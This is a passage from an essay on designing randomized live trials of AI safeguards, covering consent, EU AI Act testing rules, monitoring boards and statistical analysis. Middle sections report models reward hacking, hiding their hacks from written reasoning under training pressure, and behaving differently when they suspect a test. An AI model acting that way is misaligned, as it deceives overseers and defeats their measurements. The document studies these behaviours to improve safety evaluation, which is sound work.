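Suppose a company weakens its fraud safeguard for 100,000 users, ten of whom are fraudsters, and five of the ten now succeed instead of one. If each successful fraudster cheats 20 people, the change creates 80 more victims. All 100,000 users may have consented, but the victims did not, and they gain little or nothing from the looser safeguard.

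Researchers sometimes experiment on people without asking them. *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research* describes a voter turnout experiment in 1920s Chicago, in which the investigator randomly assigned districts to receive information and encouragement to vote. That experiment is easier to defend because a reminder to vote does hardly any harm, a defense that would not work for an experiment involving fraud.

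Keeping the weaker arm small does not fully solve the problem, because criminals can look for it. If 10% of accounts have the weaker safeguard, a fraudster who opens 20 accounts has an 88% chance of getting at least one of them. The company would have to assign people by something harder to duplicate, such as a verified identity. Even that is inadequate for the worst harms, because one person who got help making a dangerous pathogen could harm people all over the world, however small the arm is.

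### A shared minimum of protection

One proposal is to require every arm to be fit for release on its own. Before the trial, the company would exclude any version it would not be willing to give to all its users under its usual safety rules. Every arm would then meet the same minimum level of protection, and the arms could differ only in ways that don't take them below it. For example, two arms might use different filters that both pass the company's tests, or one might add a warning to a version that is already acceptable.

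In every arm, outsiders would then face only risks that the company would accept from a normal release. The rule also fits the survey evidence, from which Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that companies can make objectionable experiments acceptable by avoiding objectionable policies. But the rule works only if the minimum is high enough. A company that sets a low standard for its releases will set an equally low one for its trials, so someone outside the company should check the standard.

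The main objection to the rule is that it forbids the most informative comparisons, because a company could not switch a safeguard off for some users. Suppose 100 users per million would do serious harm with no safeguard, ten with the minimum safeguard and five with an extra one. A trial comparing the minimum with no safeguard would need roughly 100,000 users per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference. For the same chance, a trial comparing the extra safeguard with the minimum would need nearly five million per arm.

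A company can recover part of what it loses to these limits by introducing new safeguards to different groups at different times. For example, it can choose at random who gets a new filter this week and who gets it next month. Nobody loses any protection, because those who are waiting keep the version the company already considered good enough for everyone. This resembles the "staircase" that Walters and Holling recommended for salmon hatcheries.

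This reply applies only to new safeguards, so a company could still go on using an old one that does nothing. Waiting is also hard to justify if experts already agree that the new filter is much better and the company could give it to everyone today. In that case the company should do so, even though it will learn less.

Researchers can test safeguards weaker than the minimum in settings where no outsider is at risk, as in the laboratory trial with beginners. But volunteers cannot substitute for criminals, so some rival hypotheses about misuse will remain untested. That loss does not give a company the right to expose strangers to serious harm.

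### The risks of not experimenting

Refusing to experiment does not stop companies from changing their products. *Terracotta*, a paper on education, points out that a teacher who tries a new method on a whole class is running a kind of uncontrolled experiment. The students may get inferior teaching, as they might in a controlled experiment, but the teacher learns less because the class may have done well or badly for other reasons.

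Meyer and colleagues describe how Pearson Education drew criticism for randomly assigning some schools to receive encouraging messages in its educational software while others got none. Students who received no encouragement attempted more problems. If Pearson had followed its instincts and encouraged everyone, students would have attempted fewer problems, and probably nobody would have complained.

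Such mistakes can do much more harm. In the 1980s, doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide to many heart attack survivors to prevent sudden death, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats that often preceded it. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared the drugs with a placebo and found that they increased deaths. After an average of ten months, 7.7% of the patients on the drugs had died, compared with 3.0% of those on the placebo.

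The same argument applies to AI companies that loosen a safeguard. Suppose a change causes one extra serious harm per 100,000 users each week. If a company with 10 million users makes the change for everyone, it causes 100 extra harms in the first week. If it first tries the change on a random 5% of users, it causes five a week. Even if the trial took ten weeks to detect the problem, it would cause 50 extra harms, half as many as the first week of a full release.

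This argument is convincing only if the company would otherwise have made the change for everyone. If it would have kept the old safeguard, the trial adds a risk instead of reducing one. The arithmetic also leaves out moral concerns. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* lists several that Stéphane Baele raised about experiments in poor countries, including treating equal people unequally and using people as a means to knowledge. If a change is going ahead anyway and every arm meets the shared minimum, these concerns seem weaker than the case for finding out what the change does. They are much stronger when a company creates a bad arm just to learn from it.

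### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has rules for some trials of this kind. Article 60 allows companies to test certain high-risk AI systems on real people before putting them on the market. The original law applied this to the uses listed in its Annex III, such as hiring, exam marking and credit scoring. As Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60* sets out, the company must, among other things:

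- submit a testing plan to the national authority and get it approved, although silence for 30 days counts as approval unless national law says otherwise;
- register the test in an EU database;
- finish within six months, with a possible extension of six more;
- protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability;
- get participants' informed consent, with an exception for some police systems;
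- make sure that people can reverse or disregard the system's decisions and advice.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61* gives the rules on consent. Before the test, the company must explain the test's nature, aims, conditions, expected length and possible inconvenience, and tell participants how to ask for a decision to be reversed and whom to contact. Participants can refuse or leave at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged. The required disclosures do not include which version of the system each person will get, so a company could apparently still run a blind trial.

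The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended Article 60 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Section A of the Act's Annex I, such as medical devices. A new *Article 60a* lets each country decide whether to allow similar tests for products covered by Section B, such as cars and aircraft. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says the changes came into force on 27 July, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* says the wider testing rules have applied since 2 August. The main duties for high-risk systems will not start until December 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2028 for Annex I products.

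Most trials of a general chatbot's safeguards would fall outside Article 60, because general chatbots are not usually high-risk systems and a staged rollout often involves a product already on the market. Other laws, such as those on privacy and consumer protection, still apply. If the company developed its assistant as a medical device, however, the widened Article 60 might cover a trial before launch. The condition about reversing advice would be a serious obstacle in that case, because nobody can undo a stroke that a patient had after she stopped taking her medicine.

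The law protects participants more than outsiders. It does not require the consent of people a participant might harm, although it makes the company liable under existing law for damage caused during the test. It also does not require a comparison group. According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 60*, the testing plan must describe the objectives, method, population and monitoring. A national authority could reasonably ask a company to include its test arms and predictions in that plan.

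### Who can stop a trial

The people running a trial have reasons to continue it, since they want an answer and their employer may want to launch. Large medical trials therefore often have an independent monitoring board, usually a small group of doctors and statisticians. During the trial, the board reviews the results for each arm, which the researchers generally don't see, and recommends whether to continue. In the heart drug trial, the board recommended stopping encainide and flecainide early because of the deaths.

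A board for an AI trial would need harm rates for every arm, including any harm the company knew of to people who were not users. The board and the company should agree in advance on how much extra harm would end an arm, using statistical rules that allow for repeated checks of the data. The board would also need the power to enforce its decisions. Zurich's ethics committee had doubts about the Reddit experiment, but the researchers could legally ignore its recommendations. An AI company could give the board's staff direct control over the switch that moves users out of an arm, or promise publicly to follow the board's decisions.

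Under Article 60, a company that identifies a serious incident must report it and immediately reduce the risk. If it cannot reduce the risk, it must suspend or end the test. It also needs a procedure for promptly recalling the system. Under Article 76, the authorities can suspend or end a test themselves, or order changes to it. These powers are useful after a serious incident, but harm can also appear as a small increase in ordinary problems, none of them alarming by itself. A monitoring board that compares the arms of the test is more likely to notice such an increase.

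A company may have to stop a trial before anyone knows which hypothesis is true. If harmful advice is clearly more common in one arm, the company has to move those users to a safer version, even if another month of testing would have shown why. Once a new safeguard has clearly reduced serious harm, the company also has to give it at once to the users still waiting for it.

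## Which results would tell rival safety hypotheses apart

A trial can distinguish between two hypotheses only if they predict different results for at least part of it. A company can easily check this before the trial by writing the predictions in a table.

### A worked example

The sycophancy that made OpenAI withdraw its GPT-4o update in 2025 makes a good example. OpenAI raised the first two of these explanations, and the third is a plausible rival:

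1. Training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings made the model more sycophantic.
2. Memory made it more sycophantic, for example by reminding it of a user's earlier doubts.
3. The product treats each person as it always did, but vulnerable people now use it more, so a larger share of conversations goes wrong.

OpenAI also suspected that its changes did harm in combination, so a fourth hypothesis is that ratings and memory cause trouble only together.

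Suppose a company tests these explanations by training two models that differ only in whether their training used the ratings. It then randomly assigns each user a model and a memory setting, on or off. No company should give people the version that OpenAI withdrew, so all four arms use milder versions that meet the shared minimum of protection. An AI grader reads a sample of conversations and flags the sycophantic ones, without being told which arm each came from.

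Suppose the grader flagged 1% of conversations a year ago and flags 2% with the current product, which has both features. The table shows the share each hypothesis predicts. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Neither | Memory only | Ratings only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ratings | 1% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 2. Memory | 1% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| 3. Vulnerable users | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 4. Ratings and memory together | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
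| Null model | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

All four hypotheses have to account for the 2% flag rate that the company already sees, so the arm with both features cannot tell the hypotheses apart. It is still a useful check, because a 4% flag rate in that arm would count against all four.

The third hypothesis predicts everything the null model does, so it can beat the null model only by predicting something more. Suppose the company asks participants about their mental health before assigning them, and the grader flags 10.5% of vulnerable people's conversations and 0.5% of everyone else's. If vulnerable people's share of all conversations has grown from 5% to 15%, the overall flag rate doubles from 1% to 2%, even though the product treats nobody differently. The third hypothesis predicts both the gap in flag rates between the two groups and the growth in vulnerable people's share, while the null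 model predicts neither.

Memory might also lead vulnerable people to use the product more. The rate would then rise in the arms with memory, as the second hypothesis predicts, even if memory didn't make any answer worse. The company can check this by comparing how much each kind of user talks to the assistant in each arm.

### What 19 flagged conversations would mean

Suppose the grader reads 1,000 independent conversations from the memory-only arm and flags 19. The memory hypothesis predicted 2% and the ratings hypothesis 1%, so the likelihood ratio is:

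(0.02 ÷ 0.01)¹⁹ × (0.98 ÷ 0.99)⁹⁸¹ ≈ 25

Each flagged conversation doubles the ratio, and each of the other 981 lowers it by about 1%. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now be 96% sure of the memory hypothesis, and someone who had given it only a 10% chance should be about 73% sure.

This result doesn't separate the memory hypothesis from the one about vulnerable users, because both predicted 2% in that arm. The company needs the arms without memory to tell them apart. Suppose the grader checks 1,000 conversations in each arm and flags 11 with neither feature, 19 with memory only, 9 with ratings only and 21 with both. If all four hypotheses started at 25%, the probability of the memory hypothesis rises to about 96%, and that of the hypothesis combining ratings and memory falls to about 4%. The other two together have less than 1%. The company could reasonably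 stop there, because limiting memory would solve the problem under either of the two leading hypotheses.

A sample of a thousand conversations can also favour the wrong hypothesis. In the memory-only arm, 14 flagged conversations would slightly favour the ratings hypothesis, and 15 would slightly favour memory. The chance of a misleading result is about 8% if ratings are the cause (15 or more flagged) and about 10% if memory is the cause (14 or fewer).

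The calculation also assumes that the conversations are independent. Conversations with the same person usually are not, especially when the product has a memory. Suppose the sample contains ten conversations from each of 100 people, with a correlation of 0.2 between one person's conversations. The sample then carries about as much information as 360 independent conversations, and the likelihood ratio drops from 25 to about 3. The company can avoid this by sampling one conversation per person.

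The grader may also work better on one model than on the other. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, warns that an update can change a system's style, and that this can affect how well an automated grader agrees with a more trustworthy one, such as a panel of people. If training on ratings makes flattery subtler and the grader misses half of it, a true flattery rate of 2% will look like 1%, and the company will wrongly rule out the ratings as a cause. Lonkar therefore recommends checking the grader on fresh examples for each new version.

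### Harms too rare to count

Serious harms may be thousands of times rarer than flattery, so there may well be none in a trial. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind surgeons of a rule for this situation. If no harm occurs among n people, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/n. This is because, at a risk of 3/n, the chance of seeing no harm among n people is about 5%.

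With no serious harm among a million users, the true rate could therefore still be three per million. The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out in a discussion of drug safety. If only 20,000 of the million are teenagers, the limit for teenagers is 150 per million.

These limits hold only if the company would have noticed every harm. When researchers report that a treatment caused no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they studied and for how long. If a company learns of only one in ten serious harms, its limit after a million users with no known serious harm is 30 per million.

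The upper limit can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose ten million people have used an old filter without serious harm, and 10,000 have used a new one that every expert considers at least as good. The limits are 0.3 per million for the old filter and 300 per million for the new one. A company that used these limits as its estimates would always keep the old filter. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that it is better to be candid than conservative, which means starting from everything already known about the risk. If the company initially estimated the new filter's risk at one per million, with wide uncertainty, 10,000 users without serious harm would be very weak evidence and should lower that estimate only to about 0.99 per million.

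Comparing two arms is harder still. For rare harms, an 80% chance of detecting a difference with the usual 5% two-sided test requires roughly:

users per arm = 7.85 × (first rate + second rate) ÷ (difference between the rates)²

| Rates to tell apart | Users per arm | Harms expected in the whole trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | About 70 |
| 1 and 2 per 10,000 | 235,000 | About 70 |
| 1 and 2 per million | 23.5 million | About 70 |

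The number of users rises a hundredfold with each row, but the number of harms stays the same because nearly all the information comes from the harms. The largest AI companies might be able to find 47 million users. But if the harm is a death, about 24 people would die in the safer arm and 47 in the other before the test gave an answer, and no responsible monitoring board would wait that long.

### Precursor events

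A company can instead count precursor events, which are frequent, less serious events that people believe come before a rare, serious harm. Suppose an assistant encourages someone to stop taking medicine in one conversation in 1,000, and one in 1,000 of those conversations leads to a hospital stay. Serious harm then occurs in one conversation per million, the product of the two rates.

If a new filter halves the rate of bad advice, a trial needs about 47,000 conversations per arm to detect the change. It would need about 47 million per arm to detect a halving of hospital visits. Using the smaller trial to infer a reduction in harm assumes that a piece of bad advice is equally likely to lead to harm in every arm.

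The filter could easily break that assumption. Suppose it catches only blunt advice, which few people follow, and the remaining bad advice is so persuasive that one instance in 500 puts someone in hospital. Bad advice then falls by half, but hospital visits stay at one per million. The same failure occurred with the heart drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths. A company can check for this by following up a sample of the precursor events in each arm to see how many led to something worse.

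An indicator can also stop working because a company trains a model against it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run with a penalty for reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing the task properly. The penalty accidentally applied to the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small training run that was not part of any production model. Features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions during training, even as terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, a drop that looked like an improvement. The share of its hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

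If those features rose in proportion to the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. The number the model mentioned fell from 89 to 80, while the number it did not mention rose from 11 to 46, so counting only the mentioned hacks would have made the problem appear to shrink.

Two more pieces of evidence let Google tell apart rival explanations for why the model's reasoning mentioned hacking less. If the model had been hacking less, its solutions should have shown fewer signs of it, but they didn't. If mentions of hacking fade during any long training run, they should also have faded in a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, but there they stayed roughly constant. The remaining explanation is that the penalty taught the model to mention its hacks less.

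A model's written reasoning may not stay informative even if a company leaves it alone during training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that openly available models learned to cheat during training. When the researchers added a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the model still learned to cheat, but its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the task. A company therefore needs at least one indicator based on what the model did, such as the code it produced, and should keep that indicator out of training.

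### Interference between arms

Criminals who move to the arm with the weakest safeguard distort the comparison between arms. Suppose two arms each contain 1,000 would-be fraudsters. The standard filter in the first arm stops half of them, and a stricter filter in the second stops 90%. If none of them switched arms, 500 would succeed in the first and 100 in the second, a difference of 400.

Now suppose half of the 900 people stopped by the stricter filter open new accounts in the other arm, where half of them succeed. That adds 225 successes to the standard filter's total. If the company counts fraud by the account that committed it, the totals are 725 and 100, which exaggerates the benefit of the stricter filter. If it can trace people and counts fraud by the arm they started in, the totals are 500 and 325, which understates the benefit. Making both counts gives the company a wide range that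 probably contains the true benefit.

Arms can also affect each other through the company's systems. If the company keeps training its models on ratings from all four arms, the preferences of users with memory will gradually shape the model that users without memory receive. *Experimenting with AI-driven Systems* (Lees and Martin Montull, 2025) describes similar feedback loops at Meta, where engineers run thousands of advertising experiments at once on systems that feed into one another. Meta's precautions include testing changes in isolated regions before rolling them out gradually.

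Assigning whole regions or organisations instead of individuals reduces interference, because a fraudster cannot easily move to another country's version. But it leaves far fewer units to compare, so ten million users in four regions may provide less evidence than a few thousand people assigned individually.

Walters and Holling describe a compromise from the Columbia River, where dams had damaged the salmon. Managers could test habitat improvements separately on many small streams, but could repeat large hatcheries or better fish passages at upriver dams only a few times. Cuts in ocean fishing affected every population at once. Walters and Holling wanted a nested experiment, with small tests inside larger ones, to separate as many of these effects as possible. An AI company could similarly assign memory person by person and a fraud filter region by region, because the filter, unlike a memory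 setting, could give people a reason to switch accounts to commit fraud.

### When a model detects a test

A model may behave better when something in the conversation suggests it is being tested. Laboratory results would then look better than results from real use, and a model that is better at recognising tests could seem safer than it is.

*why do models task game* investigates why several models exploit loopholes in tasks. One possible reason is a crude habit, which should operate whatever the model believes about its situation. But the researchers found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's behaviour depended on its beliefs about oversight, how capable the grader was and whether it would get points for partial success. That counts against that explanation, at least for this model, and it means that clues testers leave by accident can affect a safety test's results.

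Real conversations contain fewer such clues, which is one of the main advantages of a live trial. The company can lose that advantage if it gives the model different instructions in different arms. Suppose it tells the model that someone will review its answers, but only in the arm with the new safeguard. If harm falls in that arm, the safeguard may have worked, or the model may have responded to the mention of a reviewer.

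To separate these explanations, the company could test the sentence about review and the safeguard separately, using stored conversations so that no users are involved. If the sentence alone accounts for the improvement, the company should worry about what the model does when nothing suggests a review. The instructions should be identical in all arms except for the part under test, and the grading should happen afterwards, where the model can't see it.

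### Harms that take time

Some effects start small and grow. Suppose memory raises the rate of flagged conversations steadily from 1% to 2% over ten weeks. The rate would average only 1.1% over the first two weeks, and a company would need about 163,000 conversations in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In the tenth week, it would need about 2,300 in each arm.

Each hypothesis should therefore predict when an effect will appear as well as how large it will be. If the memory hypothesis predicts no visible difference before week six, finding none after two weeks is no evidence against it. If it predicts a clear difference by week ten and none appears, it should be given somewhat less weight, even if the trial is extended by another ten weeks. Early success can also be followed by failure, as happened with the Canadian salmon hatcheries. To catch late failures, a company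 can keep a small, randomly chosen group on each version for months after the main trial ends, as long as neither version has turned out to be clearly worse.

### Analysing a staggered introduction

A company that introduces a safeguard to one group at a time has to take care over how it compares the groups. Kasza, Hooper and Forbes (2019), in *Staircase cluster randomised trial designs*, show the usual plan, which medical researchers call a stepped wedge. Applied to a new filter, with the groups in random order, it looks like this:

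| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Old | New | New | New |
| Group B | Old | Old | New | New |
| Group C | Old | Old | Old | New |

In months 2 and 3, the company can compare people who have the filter with people still waiting for it. By month 4 nobody is waiting, so the company can't make this comparison unless it adds a group that gets the filter later.

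The table also helps separate the filter's effect from outside events. If complaints jump in month 3 in every group, including the one without the filter, the cause is probably something like a news story. If they jump in each group's second month with the filter, whenever that falls, the filter is the more likely cause.

The obvious way to analyse such data can get the direction of an effect wrong. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) explains how, using an example with an early group and a late group. Similarly, suppose that a filter prevents two flagged conversations per 1,000 in its first month and ten in its second, as users get used to it, and that nothing else changes.

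| Flagged per 1,000 | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early group, filter from month 2 | 20 | 18 | 10 |
| Late group, filter from month 3 | 20 | 20 | 18 |

From month 1 to month 2, flagged conversations per 1,000 fall by two in the early group and do not change in the late group, which correctly suggests that the filter prevented two. From month 2 to month 3, the late group gets the filter and its rate falls by two, but the early group's rate falls by eight. An analyst who uses the early group as the comparison will conclude that the filter added six. The standard regression averages the two results and finds that the filter adds two flagged conversations per 1,000, although it helped everyone who had it.

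According to *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), economists call the second calculation a "forbidden comparison" because both groups already have the filter. The remedy is to compare each group that has the filter only with groups that don't have it yet.

Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, examined how often this matters in practice by using AI agents to reanalyse 1,430 results from 116 economics papers. The estimated effect changed direction in 12.0% or 14.9% of comparisons, depending on which newer method he used. Much of that was noise, and he estimates that a statistically significant result from the old method has only a 0.7–2.4% chance of pointing the wrong way. The newer methods were also less precise, with standard errors 9% or 40% larger on average. Hull notes that random assignment can rule out reversals of this kind, but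 it would not help in the filter example, because the effect there depends on how long a group has had the filter, and swapping the two groups would give the same wrong answer.

Random order does allow a more precise analysis. Roth and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs*, start from this formula:

effect = difference between groups after the change − b × difference between them before it

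When b is 0, this compares the groups only on their later rates. When b is 1, it is a difference in differences. If the order was random, any fixed b gives the right answer on average, so the analyst can choose the b that gives the least noisy estimate. The more closely each group's earlier rate predicts its later one, the more of the earlier difference the analyst should subtract.

Roth and Sant'Anna applied the method to a training programme that Chicago had introduced to its police officers in random order. The original study reported large reductions in complaints and use of force, and it influenced debates about policing. The random order was sound, but a statistical error in the analysis had inflated the results. Roth and Sant'Anna found the error and helped the original researchers correct it. The corrected analysis found no significant effect on complaints but could not exclude a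 reduction of up to 33%. With the new method, they could exclude any reduction larger than 13%.

### Looking before the end

A company has to check a trial while it runs, in case one arm is doing harm. But every check is another chance for a random fluctuation to look like an effect. If two arms are identical and the company tests for a difference five times at the usual 5% level, it has about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm.

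Lonkar mentions two established remedies. A group-sequential design fixes the number of checks in advance and sets a stricter threshold at each. With five equally spaced checks, requiring a p-value below about 1.6% every time keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. A confidence sequence is a range of plausible values for the effect that remains valid however often anyone checks the data, but it is wider than an ordinary confidence interval.

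If the company fixed the predictions beforehand and the ratings hypothesis is true, the likelihood ratio in favour of memory has at most a one in 25 chance of ever reaching 25, even if the company checks it after every conversation. This guarantee no longer holds if someone adjusts the memory hypothesis to fit the early results.

Stopping an arm for harm should require less evidence than declaring it safe, and the amount required should differ between harms. *Safety and Tolerability of Lactobacillus reuteri DSM 17938* gives an example from a small trial of a probiotic in healthy adults. For the 30 people due to take it for 56 days, the researchers set cut-offs of 29 cases of fever, 24 of diarrhoea, 15 of vomiting, seven of mild illness with bacteria in the blood and three of sepsis. If cases reached a cut-off, the study would pause for its monitoring board to review it. The researchers set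 similar cut-offs for every ten participants, so the board did not have to decide during a crisis how many cases were too many.

### When the model changes during the trial

AI companies update their products so often that a ten-week trial may outlast the model it started with. If the company replaces the model in one arm, that arm becomes a new arm, and its results from before and after the change should not be pooled. If the company has to make an urgent repair, it should apply the repair to every arm on the same day. It can then still compare the arms within the periods before and after the repair, and check whether the differences between them changed.

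Lonkar's stricter rule is to freeze a version before testing it, and to collect a fresh sample if anyone alters it afterwards. Otherwise a team can adjust a model until it does well on one set of conversations. He also recommends comparing each update with both a fixed reference version and the version it replaces. If a company accepts any update that raises the rate of flagged conversations by no more than a tenth of a percentage point, ten updates could each pass and together raise the rate from 1% to 2%.

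Lonkar notes that returning to the old version restores the software but cannot reverse what an AI agent has already done outside it, such as sending an email or deleting a customer's files. Arms that let a model act on its own therefore need tighter limits from the first day than chat-only arms do.

### What to fix in advance

Before the first user enters an arm, the company should record the predictions and starting weights, how it will sample and grade conversations, how often it will check the results, and how much harm will lead it to stop an arm. Lonkar would also have it record the smallest improvement worth having and the largest decline it will accept in anything it wants to protect, because people easily call a loss acceptable once they have seen it.

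The plan must also set how many users each arm gets. Walters and Holling worked through a case with ten similar sites and a new policy that would either halve the yield at a site or raise it by 20%. A manager who ignored the value of learning would try the policy everywhere if the chance of failure was below about 29%, and nowhere if it was higher. A manager who counted that value would try it everywhere if the chance of failure was below about 45%, and at fewer and fewer sites as the chance rose beyond that. If the same outside events affected all the sites, it was best to try the policy at fewer of them, because the manager then learned less from each additional site. So equal arms, which statisticians usually choose, are not always best for a company that also cares what happens to the users in them.

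Finally, the company should decide what it will do after each possible result. For the sycophancy trial, the plan might look like this:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Ratings hypothesis reaches 90% | Retrain without the ratings |
| Memory hypothesis reaches 90% | Limit memory for everyone |
| Ratings and memory together reach 90% | Remove whichever feature is less useful |
| Vulnerable-users hypothesis reaches 90% and beats the null model | Keep both features and add help for vulnerable users |
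| No hypothesis reaches 90% by the final date | Choose the remedy with the best average outcome under the current weights |
| The rates fit none of the predictions | Ignore the weights and look for a new explanation |
| Harm in any arm reaches its limit | Move those users to a safer version at once, whatever the weights are |

The 90% threshold is arbitrary, like the other numbers in the example, so a company should set its own by comparing the consequences of choosing the wrong remedy with those of waiting. Drawing up the table may also show that several results would lead to the same decision. The company can then drop any arm whose only purpose is to tell those results apart.
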